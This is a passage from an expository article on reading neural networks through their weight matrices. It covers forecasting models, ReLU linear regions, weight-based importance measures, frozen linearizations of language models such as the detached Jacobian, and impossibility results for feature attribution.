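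Choosing the order carefully shortens the explanations, but they still contain about 30 of the 64 inputs, far too many to keep in mind. Smaller sufficient reasons may exist, and one could search for them with integer programming, a general method for optimizing yes-or-no choices. Hoarau and colleagues consider this impractical for large numbers of inputs. Sufficient reasons also tend to get longer as more outputs compete. On artificial data with eight inputs, the average reason contained 5.6 inputs when there were four outputs and 6.9 when there were eight.

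### Forecasts with hundreds of outputs

A matrix with many outputs is easier to read if the outputs don't compete and have a natural order, as in linear forecasting models. Such a model might use 720 past hours of a measurement to predict the next 336, which takes 241,920 weights. Each row predicts one future hour, and there is no softmax to make the outputs compete. Neighbouring rows predict neighbouring hours and should look similar, so one can draw the whole matrix as a heat map and look for stripes instead of reading each row. A heat map for a digit classifier is less informative because the order of its ten rows is arbitrary.

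A well-known model of this kind is DLinear, from *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (2022). It calculates the trend, a moving average of the past values, and subtracts it from those values to get the seasonal part. One matrix turns the trend into a forecast, another does the same for the seasonal part, and the model adds the two forecasts. DLinear matched or beat the transformers of its time on standard benchmarks. According to *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (2026), better transformers have appeared since, and practitioners see advantages in them when several related measurements matter. But another linear model with only 10,000 to 50,000 trained parameters has matched one of these newer transformers.

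*Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* presents the weights as direct evidence of how the model works. In data with 24 time steps a day, the weights were larger at steps about a week apart, which suggests that the model had learned a weekly cycle. To get a smooth picture, the researchers gave all weights the same starting value instead of random ones. This probably matters because neighbouring hours are strongly correlated, so training has little effect on the differences between their weights, and random starting values would remain as noise. The weekly peaks must come from the data, but part of the smoothness between them may come from the starting values.

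The two matrices are also less informative than they seem. Toner and Darlow (2024), in *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models*, write the moving average as a fixed matrix D, so that the trend is Dx and the seasonal part is x − Dx. If B is the seasonal matrix and C the trend matrix, the forecast without its offsets is

B(x − Dx) + CDx = (B − BD + CD)x

which is a single matrix times x. Any matrix A can arise this way, for example by setting both B and C to A. DLinear can therefore represent exactly the same forecasts as ordinary linear regression.

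It follows that many different pairs of B and C give the same forecasts. For any matrix X of the right size, one can add XD to B and subtract X(I − D) from C, where I is the matrix that leaves its input unchanged. The two changes cancel because D(I − D) equals (I − D)D. A model with two past values and one forecast shows the effect. Let the trend be the average of the two values, and let the past values be 4 and 10. The trend is then (7, 7) and the seasonal part (−3, 3):

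| Seasonal weights | Trend weights | Seasonal forecast | Trend forecast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| (5, 6) | (3, −2) | 3 | 7 | 10 |

Both models always predict that the last value will repeat, so their combined matrix is (0, 1). The second model does not extrapolate a downward trend, although its trend weights alone could be read that way. Interpreting the trend and seasonal matrices separately therefore requires another reason to prefer one pair over the others, such as a penalty that selects it.

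Toner and Darlow found similar equivalences for other popular variants. Some subtract the most recent value from the past values and add it back to the forecast. The weights in each row then sum to one, so raising all past values by 5 raises every forecast by 5. Others also divide by the standard deviation of the past values and reverse this at the end, which makes the offset proportional to that standard deviation.

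Experiments confirmed that these variants hardly differ. Toner and Darlow trained four variants on the same hourly data and recovered each combined matrix by testing the model on basic inputs, as described at the start. The four matrices looked nearly identical to one another and to the solution given directly by a linear regression formula. In 23 of 32 comparisons across eight data sets, the formula's solution forecast better than the models trained step by step. The combined matrix is more trustworthy because it depends little on which variant the designer chose.

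### A table of next words

The transformer without inner layers that Elhage and colleagues analysed has far more outputs, and they compete. It amounts to a single table with a score for each pair of tokens, and only the current token's column is active at any time.

This removes much of the difficulty with the softmax, because each column always produces the same probabilities. We can therefore convert each column's scores to probabilities once and read off how likely "Obama" is after "Barack". This is impossible with pixels, because the probabilities depend on all the pixels together.

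Scores from different columns are not comparable, because adding the same number to every score in a column leaves the probabilities unchanged, and that number can differ between columns. In a vocabulary of three tokens, a score of 5 gives the first token a probability of 33% if the column is (5, 5, 5), while a score of 1 gives it 96% if the column is (1, −3, −3). The tokens that "Obama" is most likely to follow are therefore the ones with the highest probabilities in its row, which may not have the highest scores.

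The size of the table is a bigger obstacle. With 50,000 tokens it has 2.5 billion entries, and reading one per second nonstop would take 79 years. A person can look up any pair of tokens but can't read them all, so anyone searching for surprising entries has to guess where to look or have a program select them.

The table's entries also depend on one another. If there are 768 internal numbers between the two matrices, as in GPT-2, the matrices together contain only about 77 million weights, too few to set 2.5 billion entries separately. Changing one weight therefore changes a whole row or column of the table. An odd entry may be a side effect of fitting other pairs of tokens, and the table alone does not show which pairs.

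## What a nonlinear hidden layer changes

Exclusive-or outputs yes if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. No single matrix can compute it, because even a separate curve for each input cannot, by the earlier argument about interactions. With weights w1 and w2 and bias b, the scores of (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to w1 + w2 + 2b, and so do the scores of (1, 0) and (0, 1). If yes means a score of at least zero, the first total would have to be negative and the second zero or more, which is impossible because the totals are equal.

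### Two units that take turns

A hidden layer with two ReLU units is enough:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

z = h1 + h2

The score z is 1 for (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 0 for (0, 0) and (1, 1). An offset of −0.5 makes the output positive for the first two inputs and negative for the other two, so its sign gives the right answer for all four.

Now let the inputs take any value between 0 and 1. If x1 is larger than x2, only the first hidden unit is active and the score is x1 − x2, so the weight of x1 is +1. If x1 is smaller, only the second is active and the score is x2 − x1, so the weight of x1 is −1. No single number describes how x1 affects the score. With x2 at 0.5, raising x1 from 0 to 0.5 lowers the score from 0.5 to 0, and raising x1 to 1 returns it to 0.5. Someone who compared only the scores at x1 = 0 and x1 = 1 would conclude that x1 has no effect.

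The network is still easy to understand, since one unit measures how far x1 exceeds x2 and the other measures the reverse. (A bilinear layer, which multiplies inputs together, can compute exclusive-or without any switching.)

### A matrix for each pattern of active units

Every ReLU network switches between matrices in this way. Let W1 be the matrix into the hidden layer and W2 the matrix out of it, with offsets b1 and b2. For an input x, let D(x) be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active hidden unit and a 0 for each inactive one. Multiplying the hidden scores by D(x) has the same result as applying the ReLU, so

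z = W2 D(x) (W1 x + b1) + b2

For inputs with the same D(x), the network is a single-matrix network with weights W2 D(x) W1. In the exclusive-or network, W1 has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and W2 is (1, 1). The product is (1, −1) when only the first hidden unit is active and (−1, 1) when only the second is.

Each additional hidden layer adds one more switching matrix and one more weight matrix to the product. Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026), in *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, use this product to look for training labels that, if biased, could have changed a decision about a particular person. One of their two methods ranks the training examples by how many hidden units are in the same state as for that person, assuming that similar patterns of active units give similar matrices.

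The exact results for single matrices still hold within one region, the set of inputs that share a pattern of active units. The contributions and the offset add up to the score, and one multiplication gives the effect of any change that doesn't switch a unit on or off. At the input (0.6, 0.5), the exclusive-or network has a weight of +1 for x1. This weight gives the correct effect for any increase in x1, but only for decreases of up to 0.1.

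With a smooth activation function such as the sigmoid, there are no regions. One can instead replace the ones and zeros in D(x) with the slope of the activation function at each hidden unit. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (Moon, 2025) does this with tools from control engineering. The resulting matrix changes gradually with the input and is exact only for infinitely small changes in the input. In Moon's examples, which have only a few hidden units, moving to another input could change which unit mattered most.

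### How many matrices there are

In a network with one hidden layer, each hidden unit switches at a straight boundary, which is a line if there are two inputs and a plane if there are three. Unless boundaries happen to coincide or run parallel, m hidden units and n inputs give

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n)

regions, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the m units. Three units and two inputs give 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 regions. The exclusive-or network has only two because both of its units switch along the same line.

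A unit in a second hidden layer can create more regions than another unit in the first layer, because its boundary bends wherever it crosses a first-layer boundary. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) illustrates this with a boundary that forms a ring through six of seven regions and cuts each in two, increasing the total to 13. A fourth unit in the first layer would have increased it to only 11.

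*DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026) restates Guido Montúfar's result that the largest possible number of regions grows exponentially with the number of layers. But reaching such numbers requires carefully coordinated weights. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved that for typical random starting weights, the average number of regions has an upper limit that depends on the number of units and inputs but not on the number of layers. In their experiments, training changed the number little, even when the networks had to memorize random labels.

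Exact counts by Gaines and Bi fit this well. They trained small networks with four inputs to separate three clusters of points and listed every region. The last column applies the formula above to the same number of units in a single layer:

| Hidden layers of 16 units | Average number of regions after training | Regions with all units in one layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,517 | 2,517 |
| 2 | 42,243 | 41,449 |
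| 3 | 223,000 | 213,053 |
| 4 | 624,000 | 679,121 |

Training can greatly reduce the number of regions when the task is too hard. In *Expressivity Saturation*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained networks with three layers of 32 units on random points in a square, each with a random label. The networks started with about 1,150 regions in the square. After 50,000 passes through the data, they had about 4,229 if there were 500 points, but only 41 if there were 10,000. The networks trained on 10,000 points had failed to learn a useful boundary between the labels, so a small number of regions can mean that a network has learned very little.

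There are too many matrices to read one by one. For a network that predicts house prices from eight inputs with 128 hidden units, Gaines and Bi gave up listing the regions after eight million. But the matrices of one network have much in common. With one hidden layer, W2 D(x) W1 is a sum over the active units, where each unit's term is its outgoing weights times its incoming weights. Crossing a region boundary adds or removes one term. A single layer of 128 units with eight inputs allows about 1.5 trillion matrices, all built from the same 128 terms.

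It can therefore make sense to read the hidden units instead of the matrices. *Visual Neural Decomposition to Explain Multivariate Data Sets* (Knittel, Lalama and colleagues, 2020) does this for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, for example to help engineers find out when a chip behaves badly. Each unit always rises with some inputs and falls with others, so it is easier to understand than the whole network. Because the output has no offset, it can be high only if at least one unit with a positive outgoing weight is active. Each of those units suggests one set of conditions for a high output. A second hidden layer makes this harder because its units receive their inputs from other hidden units, which, unlike the input variables, have no names.

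### Multiplying the weights anyway

Researchers who want a single number for each input have often multiplied the weight matrices and ignored the activation function. The measure named after the ecologist Julian Olden is the product W2W1. *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* (Mendez, Broadhurst and Reinke, 2020) derives it from a network with two linear layers, where it is exact, and then applies it to a network with sigmoids. G. David Garson's older measure, published in 1991, calculates each input's share of the absolute weight products for each hidden unit, then adds these shares over all hidden units.

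For the exclusive-or network, Olden's measure gives

W2W1 = (1 − 1, −1 + 1) = (0, 0)

This suggests that neither input matters, although the output depends only on the two inputs. R Documentation's *Variable importance using connection weights*, the manual page for a program that calculates the measure, presents such cancellation as an advantage over Garson's method. Cancellation is an advantage in a linear network, where all paths are always open. In the exclusive-or network, one path is closed whenever the other is open, so their effects never cancel. The product W2W1 is the matrix for inputs that activate every hidden unit, and no input to this network does that.

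Garson's measure gives each input a share of 50%, which is reasonable. But it gives the same shares if the second hidden unit's outgoing weight is −1 instead of 1. The network then computes x1 − x2, so increasing x1 always raises the score and increasing x2 always lowers it, but the measure shows neither direction.

Olden's measure can also have the wrong sign. Take the network

z = ReLU(x1) − 3 × ReLU(x1 − 10)

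and suppose that x1 is always between 0 and 5. The second unit is never active, so x1 has a weight of +1 in every case. The product of the weights is 1 − 3 = −2, because it leaves out the offset of −10 that keeps the second unit inactive. *Opportunities and challenges in interpretable deep learning for drug sensitivity prediction* warns of both problems, cancelling signs and large weights that are rarely active, in its discussion of a simpler measure that sums the weights out of each input.

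The product often works better than these examples suggest. *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance* (Olden, Joy and Death, 2004) tested several measures on simulated data with known input importance. The average similarity between the true and estimated rankings was 0.92 for the product and between 0.28 and 0.74 for the others. Garson's measure, which ecologists used most, did worst. The product probably does well when each input always pushes the output in the same direction, because the paths from that input then mostly agree in sign.

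The measures may also agree when a network is close to linear. *Understanding the input-output relationship of neural networks in the time series forecasting* (Rodríguez-García and Cárdenas-Montes, 2021) applied both to a network with 55 hidden ReLU units that predicts radon levels in an underground laboratory from the past 12 weeks. Both ranked the most recent week first. That ranking is plausible, since the network's typical error was only about 8% lower than that of a rule that repeats the last value.

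A safer method is to calculate the output's slope with respect to each input in every case, which accounts for the activation functions. *NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2020) provides a program for this. In the exclusive-or network, if x1 is larger than x2 in half the cases, the slope for x1 averages 0, which is as uninformative as the product, but its standard deviation of 1 shows that it varies. Averaging the squared slopes also prevents positive and negative slopes from cancelling. However, an input that matters a lot in only a few cases can still seem unimportant (*Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks*, 2023). For example, a slope of 5 in 1% of cases and 0 in the rest gives an average square of 0.25, the same as a slope of 0.5 everywhere.

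### One matrix applied many times

A network can have nonlinear steps between input and output even if it has only one trained matrix. In a recurrent network, the matrix can be square and act repeatedly on its own results:

a(t + 1) = f(W a(t) + b)

Here a(t) lists the units' values at step t, and f is the activation function. Some units may hold the input at the start, and others may hold the output at the end. Each weight now links two units within one step, and the input affects the output through chains of these links.

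Take three units with a ReLU. Unit 1 has a weight of −1 to unit 2, unit 2 has a weight of −1 to unit 3, and all other weights are zero. Unit 2 has an offset of 5 and unit 3 an offset of 10:

| Unit 1 at the start | Unit 2 after one step | Unit 3 after two steps | Unit 3 after two steps without the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 | 0 | 10 | 13 |

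Although the matrix has a zero for the link from unit 1 to unit 3, raising unit 1 raises unit 3 two steps later. This effect stops when unit 1 reaches 5 and unit 2 switches off.

Without the ReLU, the effect is the same for every starting value. Two steps multiply the starting values by W twice, which gives W²a(0) apart from the offsets, and t steps multiply them by Wᵗ. The entry of W² from unit 1 to unit 3 is (−1) × (−1) = 1, which matches the last column. A recurrent network without an activation function is therefore still a single-matrix network, but the matrix to read is Wᵗ rather than W. Eigenvectors make these powers easier to understand because they are patterns that W only rescales, each by a factor called its eigenvalue. Over ten steps, a pattern with an eigenvalue of 0.9 shrinks to 35% of its original size, and one with an eigenvalue of 1.1 grows to 2.6 times its original size.

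The ReLU puts a switching matrix between successive copies of W, and the active units can differ at each step. The network behaves like a deep network that uses the same weights in every layer. The number of paths also grows quickly. In a network of 100 connected units, 100 million paths lead from one unit to another in five steps. The visualization tool *NeuroVis* therefore colours both the units and the connections according to their activity while the network runs.

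In a Hopfield network, which John Hopfield described in 1982 as a model of memory, each entry of the matrix has an exact meaning. Every unit is either 1 or −1. In the simplest version, the weight between two units is the number of stored patterns in which they agree minus the number in which they differ. Each unit in turn is then set to the sign of the weighted sum of the other units' values, and this repeats until no unit changes.

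Suppose the network stores only the pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) and starts from (1, −1, −1, −1). The second unit's score is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so it changes to 1, which restores the pattern. But if the network starts from (−1, −1, 1, −1), it settles in (−1, −1, 1, 1), the opposite of the stored pattern, because the weights record only which units agree. With several stored patterns, it can also settle in mixtures of them. We generally have to run the steps to find out where a given start leads, even though we know what every entry stands for.

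## A separate matrix for each input

In a ReLU network, one matrix applies to all inputs within a region, but language models and many image classifiers now use smooth activation functions and have no such regions. We can still get a matrix for any single input by fixing every nonlinear part of the network at the value it takes for that input and multiplying out the rest. This matrix again links the input directly to the output, but we have to compute a new one for each input.

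### Freezing the nonlinear parts

The method needs each layer to have the form A(x)x, where A(x) is a matrix that may depend on the layer's input x. We run the network once, record every A(x) and from then on treat it as a constant. All layers are then linear, and their matrices multiply into one. The main nonlinear layers fit this form as follows:

| Layer | What it computes | What to freeze |
|---|---|---|
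| ReLU | Each number u, or zero if u is negative | A factor of 1 or 0 for each unit |
| Gated activation, such as Swish | u × sigmoid(u) | The sigmoid |
| Normalisation | The list x divided by a measure of its overall size | The divisor |
| Attention | A weighted average over tokens, with weights from a softmax | The weights |

Take a network that divides its two inputs by their length, computes one unit with weights (5, −2.5) and applies Swish. The input (3, 4) has a length of 5, so the normalised input is (0.6, 0.8). The unit's score is 3 − 2 = 1, and the sigmoid of 1 is 0.731. With the divisor and the sigmoid frozen, the matrix is

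0.731 × (5, −2.5) / 5 = (0.731, −0.366)

and multiplying it by (3, 4) gives 0.731, which is exactly the network's output.

Attention is the part of a transformer that passes information between tokens. If attention gives two tokens x1 and x2 weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the receiving token gets 0.7 Vx1 + 0.3 Vx2, where V is a trained matrix. The weights depend on the tokens in a complicated way, but if we hold them constant, the matrix that multiplies x1 is 0.7V.

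*Instance-wise Linearization of Neural Network for Model Interpretation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) covers the remaining parts of a typical image classifier. A convolution is already linear. Max pooling, which keeps the largest of a few neighbouring numbers, becomes linear once we fix which number it keeps. A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, which adds 1 to each diagonal entry of the layer's matrix.

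### The right value with the wrong slope

If the input in the example doubles from (3, 4) to (6, 8), normalisation cancels the change and the output stays at 0.731, but the frozen matrix predicts 1.462. The matrix gives the correct output at (3, 4) but doesn't correctly predict how the output responds when the input changes.

The reason is easiest to see with one input. Write the function as f(x) = x × g(x) and freeze g. The frozen factor g(x) times x gives the right value by definition, but the slope of f is

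f′(x) = g(x) + x × g′(x)

and freezing drops the last term. That term describes how the input changes the frozen part. GELU, another gated activation, multiplies each number by the probability that a standard normal variable is smaller than it. The table includes two cases of it:

| Function | Input | Output | Frozen factor | True slope | True slope × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
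| x² | 3 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| GELU | −0.75 | −0.17 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GELU | −2 | −0.05 | 0.02 | −0.09 | 0.17 |
| Always 10 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the frozen factor times the input equals the output. But for GELU at −2, the factor is positive even though raising the input lowers the output. In the last row, the whole output is attributed to the input, although the input has no effect on it.

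Exact reconstruction of a network's output is weak evidence that a matrix explains the network. Any function f of one input can be written as g(x)x, with g(x) = f(x) / x, unless x is zero. With several inputs, infinitely many choices of weights give the same output. If a network outputs 6 for the input (1, 2), then the weights (6, 0), (0, 3) and (2, 2) all reproduce it, and finding them requires knowing only the input and the output.

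Freezing the network's own parts narrows the choice of matrix but can still leave more than one. Suppose a layer multiplies two quantities, a = 2 and b = 3. If we freeze a, we attribute the whole output of 6 to b, but we could instead freeze b and attribute it all to a.

The ordinary Jacobian is the matrix of true slopes. It correctly describes the effect of very small changes, but multiplying it by the input does not generally return the output. For the product of a and b at a = 2 and b = 3, the slopes are 3 and 2, and 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 is 12, twice the true output. In the example with normalisation, the slopes are (0.816, −0.612), and multiplying them by (3, 4) gives 0. Slopes do reproduce the output if scaling all the inputs by any positive factor scales the output by the same factor, as in a ReLU network without offsets.

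*OMENN* (Wróbel, Janusz and colleagues, 2024) presents GELU at −0.75 as a failure of the gradient, because a slope of zero hides the input's contribution to an output of −0.17. But the slope correctly measures the effect of a small change to this input, which is almost none. The frozen factor shows how the network computed the value once all the gates were set, but leaves out how the inputs helped set them. In a transformer, a word that matters only because it draws attention away from another word may therefore be assigned almost no contribution.

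### Offsets that carry most of the answer

Most networks have offsets. Freezing combines them into a list b, so the output is Wx + b. A unit that computes ReLU(x + 5) outputs 6 when x is 1, and 5 of that comes from its offset. When x is −6, the unit is inactive and its offset contributes nothing. So b depends on which units the input activates, and it can carry a lot of information about the input.

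Li and colleagues measured how much by classifying images with only one of the two terms:

| Network and images | Wx alone | b alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 99.3% | 16.0% | 99.2% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 18.2% | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 (100 kinds) | 15.8% | 63.3% | 79.1% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet (1,000 kinds) | 6.3% | 63.5% | 78.7% |

On MNIST, W accounts for nearly all of the calculation, but in the larger networks W alone would usually give the wrong answer. Li and colleagues attribute the large offsets to batch normalisation, which rescales and shifts each layer's numbers, and suggest training networks without it.

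OMENN instead assigns the offsets to places in the image. It adds a channel to the image, alongside the colours, in which every pixel has the value 1. Each layer's offset then becomes an ordinary weight on this constant, so the product of the frozen matrices includes the offsets. Every pixel gets one number for its colours and another for the constant, and all these numbers add up to exactly the score. Even a black pixel can now receive some credit, but its share of the offsets depends on how OMENN divides them, and other divisions would also add up to the score.

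Wróbel and colleagues tested OMENN on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds assembled from known parts, where it slightly outperformed the best competing method for a vision transformer. They also replaced random parts of ordinary photos with zeros and measured how well each explanation predicted the change in the network's score. OMENN had the highest correlation, but it was only 0.053, compared with 0.032 for the plain gradient and about zero for random explanations. So although OMENN accounts for the score exactly, it was almost useless for predicting how the score would change. The images that users see are not exact, because the method drops negative contributions, removes outliers and smooths the rest.

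An exact division of the output can be more useful when there are only a few parts. Park, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion*, study networks for self-driving cars that combine a camera with radar or laser scans. They run the network on all the sensors and record the ratio of output to input at every activation function, along with the divisors of some normalisation layers. They then hold these values fixed and send each sensor's data, and the offsets, through the network separately. The results add up to the original output, so engineers can see how much of a detection came through the camera. This doesn't show what the network would detect if the radar failed, because the recorded values would then be different.

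### Networks built to have a matrix that lines up with the input

Even an exact matrix may look like noise. B-cos networks, which Moritz Böhle and colleagues introduced in 2022, address this by changing the layers themselves. They have no offsets, and each unit computes

(ŵ·x) × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B − 1)

where ŵ is the unit's list of weights scaled to length 1, cos(x, ŵ) is the cosine of the angle between the weights and the input, and B is a number that the designer chooses. With B = 1, this is an ordinary linear unit. With a larger B, the output shrinks when the input points in a different direction from the weights.

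For the input (3, 4) and weights of (1, 0), the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 3 with B = 1 and 1.8 with B = 2. Weights of (0.6, 0.8) point in the same direction as the input and give an output of 5 for every B, which is the maximum for weights of length 1. Training that rewards high scores for the correct answer therefore pushes the weights towards patterns that occur in the inputs, and the matrix for an input tends to resemble the patterns the network detected in it.

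The frozen matrix still gives the output's value but not its slopes. In the example with an output of 1.8, the matrix is (0.6, 0), so the second input seems to have no effect. The true slopes are (0.984, −0.288), because raising the second input turns the input vector further away from the weights and lowers the output. Multiplying the input vector by either the frozen matrix or the matrix of slopes gives exactly 1.8.

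Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to language models in *B-cos LM*. They start from BERT and two similar models, remove all offsets, replace the linear layers with B-cos layers at B = 1.5, and train the resulting models on a classification task. A word's contribution is its embedding (the list of numbers that represents it) multiplied by its part of the frozen matrix. BERT's accuracy fell by at most about one percentage point on news topics and hate speech, and by 4.2 points on film reviews.

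To test the explanations, they hid the words that each method ranked highest and recorded how far the probability of the predicted answer fell. The average drops, in percentage points, were:

| Explanation | News topics | Film reviews | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best other method on ordinary BERT | 52 | 58 | 45 |
| Best other method on B-cos BERT | 58 | 70 | 45 |
| Frozen matrix of B-cos BERT | 64 | 75 | 60 |

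Here the frozen matrix did predict the effect of a large change better than competing methods, including those applied to the same model. Five students of computer science or computational linguistics also rated 50 explanations of each kind and found those from B-cos BERT easier to understand and closer to their own reasoning.

With B = 2.5, the pressure to align made the model rely on very few words and make cruder decisions. Of the test posts containing the word "black", 49% had a positive label for hate speech. Ordinary BERT labelled 53% of them positive, while B-cos BERT labelled 57% positive with B = 1.5 and 74% with B = 2.5. The explanations make such a bias easier to notice, but the design also made it worse. Wang and colleagues tested only text classifiers, not models that generate text.

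### Language models as one matrix per token

The most ambitious use of freezing needs no retraining. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, applied it to the open-weight models Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 4, Ministral and OLMo 2, including a compressed version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. Most linear layers in such models have no offsets, so all parts fit the form A(x)x. Elhage and colleagues had earlier frozen attention in small transformers with no other nonlinear layers.

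The input to such a model is one embedding per token, and its last layer produces a list of numbers that it then converts into scores for the next token. Freezing gives one matrix J_i for each token i, and

output = J_1 x_1 + J_2 x_2 + … + J_k x_k

In the three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, each embedding has 3,072 numbers, so each matrix has over nine million entries. Each J_i multiplies only the embedding of its own token, but its entries depend on the whole text. Golden calls these matrices the detached Jacobian, after the software command that marks part of a calculation as constant.

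The sum reproduced the model's output with a relative error of about 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻³ in 16-bit arithmetic. In the final version of the paper, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025), the error was below 10⁻¹³ in 64-bit arithmetic for models of up to 14 billion parameters. The ordinary Jacobian did not come close to reproducing the output. The sum's error shrinks as the arithmetic gets more precise, so it comes from rounding. This confirms that the algebra is right, but doesn't by itself show that the matrices explain anything.

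Golden found better evidence inside the matrices. A singular value decomposition showed that a few patterns account for almost all of each matrix. One measure of this is the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It equals 1 if there is only one pattern. The toy matrix from the start has a stable rank of 1.25. Averaged over 100 short phrases, the stable rank of the first token's matrix was 1.06 in a Llama 3 model and 1.01 in a Qwen 3 model.

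The patterns often correspond to words. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", the small Llama model predicted "most", and the strongest output patterns were closest to words such as "most" and "first". The input patterns were closest to "bridge", "Marin" and "is", and to other words with no clear relation to the text. The same analysis works for the output of each layer. In the largest Qwen model tested, early layers gave unintelligible results, related words were clear by layer 25, and the last layers added terms such as "span", "deck" and "coastline".

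As in the Discriminative Lexicon Model, there is always a nearest word, so a single match is weak evidence. A group of related words is harder to explain as chance. For 38 of the 100 phrases, the Qwen model's patterns included related words in other languages, mainly Chinese. For "The broken", these included the Chinese words for bicycle, vase, necklace and window. Llama's patterns contained few such words.

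Golden also tried to steer models by computing a matrix for "The Golden Gate" at a middle layer, applying it to other text, and mixing the result into the normal calculation. Given "Here is a painting of the", a Qwen model continued with the Golden Gate Bridge. Given "I went to new york to see the", a Gemma model invented a Broadway show called "The Golden Gate Bridge Bridge". Golden takes this as validation that the matrices capture meanings. The experiment shows that the matrices' output patterns affect what the model writes. It is much weaker evidence about the input patterns, because a matrix with only one strong pattern produces nearly the same output pattern for any text, differing only in strength.

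The method's main limit, which Golden acknowledges, is that the matrices hold only at the exact input for which they were computed. Even a short distance away, they would be extremely different. Golden therefore calls the models pointwise linear, in contrast to ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear. Golden adds that this matters less for language models, since real inputs are always the embeddings of actual tokens and nobody needs the points in between. But readers often want to know what would happen if one word were different, which requires computing the matrices again. This took about 10 seconds for eight tokens with the small Llama model. A faster method that finds only the strongest patterns can handle a few hundred tokens.

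In ReLU networks without offsets, the problem is smaller because the same matrix gives both the value and the slope. *Equivalent linear mappings of deep networks are a promising path for biology* (Arcadia Science, 2025) describes how Golden and two colleagues used such networks to relate genes to traits. In simulated data, where they knew the correct answer, averaging the matrices over many inputs recovered the effect of each gene, and averaging over chosen combinations of genes recovered how pairs of genes interact. Arcadia Science calls the remaining work a data problem, since there are many linear models to interpret instead of one nonlinear one.

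A network without offsets is limited in what it can compute. Doubling its input must double its output, so it cannot represent an effect that starts only above a threshold unless it also receives a constant input, which acts as an offset.

### Two demands that no map can meet

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove that offsets cause a problem for every method that gives each input one number. They consider piecewise linear functions, such as ReLU networks, and two demands that both seem natural:

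| Demand | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Weak dependence | Within a region where the network is linear, the numbers stay the same and depend only on that region's weights and offset |
| Completeness | One can calculate the output from the numbers and the input |

With D inputs, the network in one region has D weights and one offset, which makes D + 1 numbers. Weak dependence requires the method to turn these into a map of D numbers, so two regions with different weights or offsets must sometimes get the same map. Completeness then requires both to give the same output for every input in the region. That is impossible unless their weights and offsets are equal. (Strictly, one could hide the extra number by interleaving digits, so the proof assumes that the method has no such tricks.)

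For a ReLU network, the region's weights meet the first demand but omit the offset. OMENN's contributions add up to the score, but they change from one input to the next even within a region. Integrated gradients also add up. Srinivas and Fleuret show what this costs with a function that equals x1 + 3x2 when both inputs are at most 1, and 3x1 + x2 when both are larger. With a baseline of (0, 0), the shares are:

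| Input | Share of x1 | Share of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

At all three points, the output is three times as sensitive to x1 as to x2, yet x2 seems more important in the first row and equally important in the second.

The conflict disappears if the network has no offsets, or if the baseline lies in the same linear region as the input, which is always true of a single-matrix network. For other networks, Srinivas and Fleuret propose giving credit to the offsets as well as the inputs. For example, the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) equals 1 at x = 2, where its slope is zero, so the input gets no credit and the outer offset of 1 gets all of it. This meets both demands, but someone now has to interpret a number for every offset in the network. Merging these numbers into one image makes the explanation approximate again.

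### When attributions are no better than guessing

Suppose a bank's customer wants to know whether a higher credit score would improve their chance of getting a loan. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether attributions from complete and linear methods can answer such questions about changes near a given input. A method is complete, in a narrower sense than above, if the attributions add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the attribution its own function would get alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

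A model with one input shows the difficulty. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 10, and compare two models:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 10 | Attribution | Effect of a small increase at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output equals the input | 0 | 10 | 10 | Output rises |
| Output climbs to 11 at an input of 9, then falls by 1 per unit | 0 | 10 | 10 | Output falls |

Completeness requires both attributions to be 10, so they don't show which way the output will move. Linearity extends the problem to models with many inputs. A frozen factor has the same weakness here, since it must be 1 in both cases to turn an input of 10 into an output of 10.

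The general theorem shows that no rule that uses such attributions to choose between two possible behaviours near an input is guaranteed to beat random guessing. It assumes that the input can vary around its current value and that the baseline includes values outside the range of changes in question. It also assumes that the models are flexible enough to bend between that range and the baseline values outside it, as ReLU networks of reasonable size are. Linear models are not this flexible, and most attribution methods give correct answers for them.

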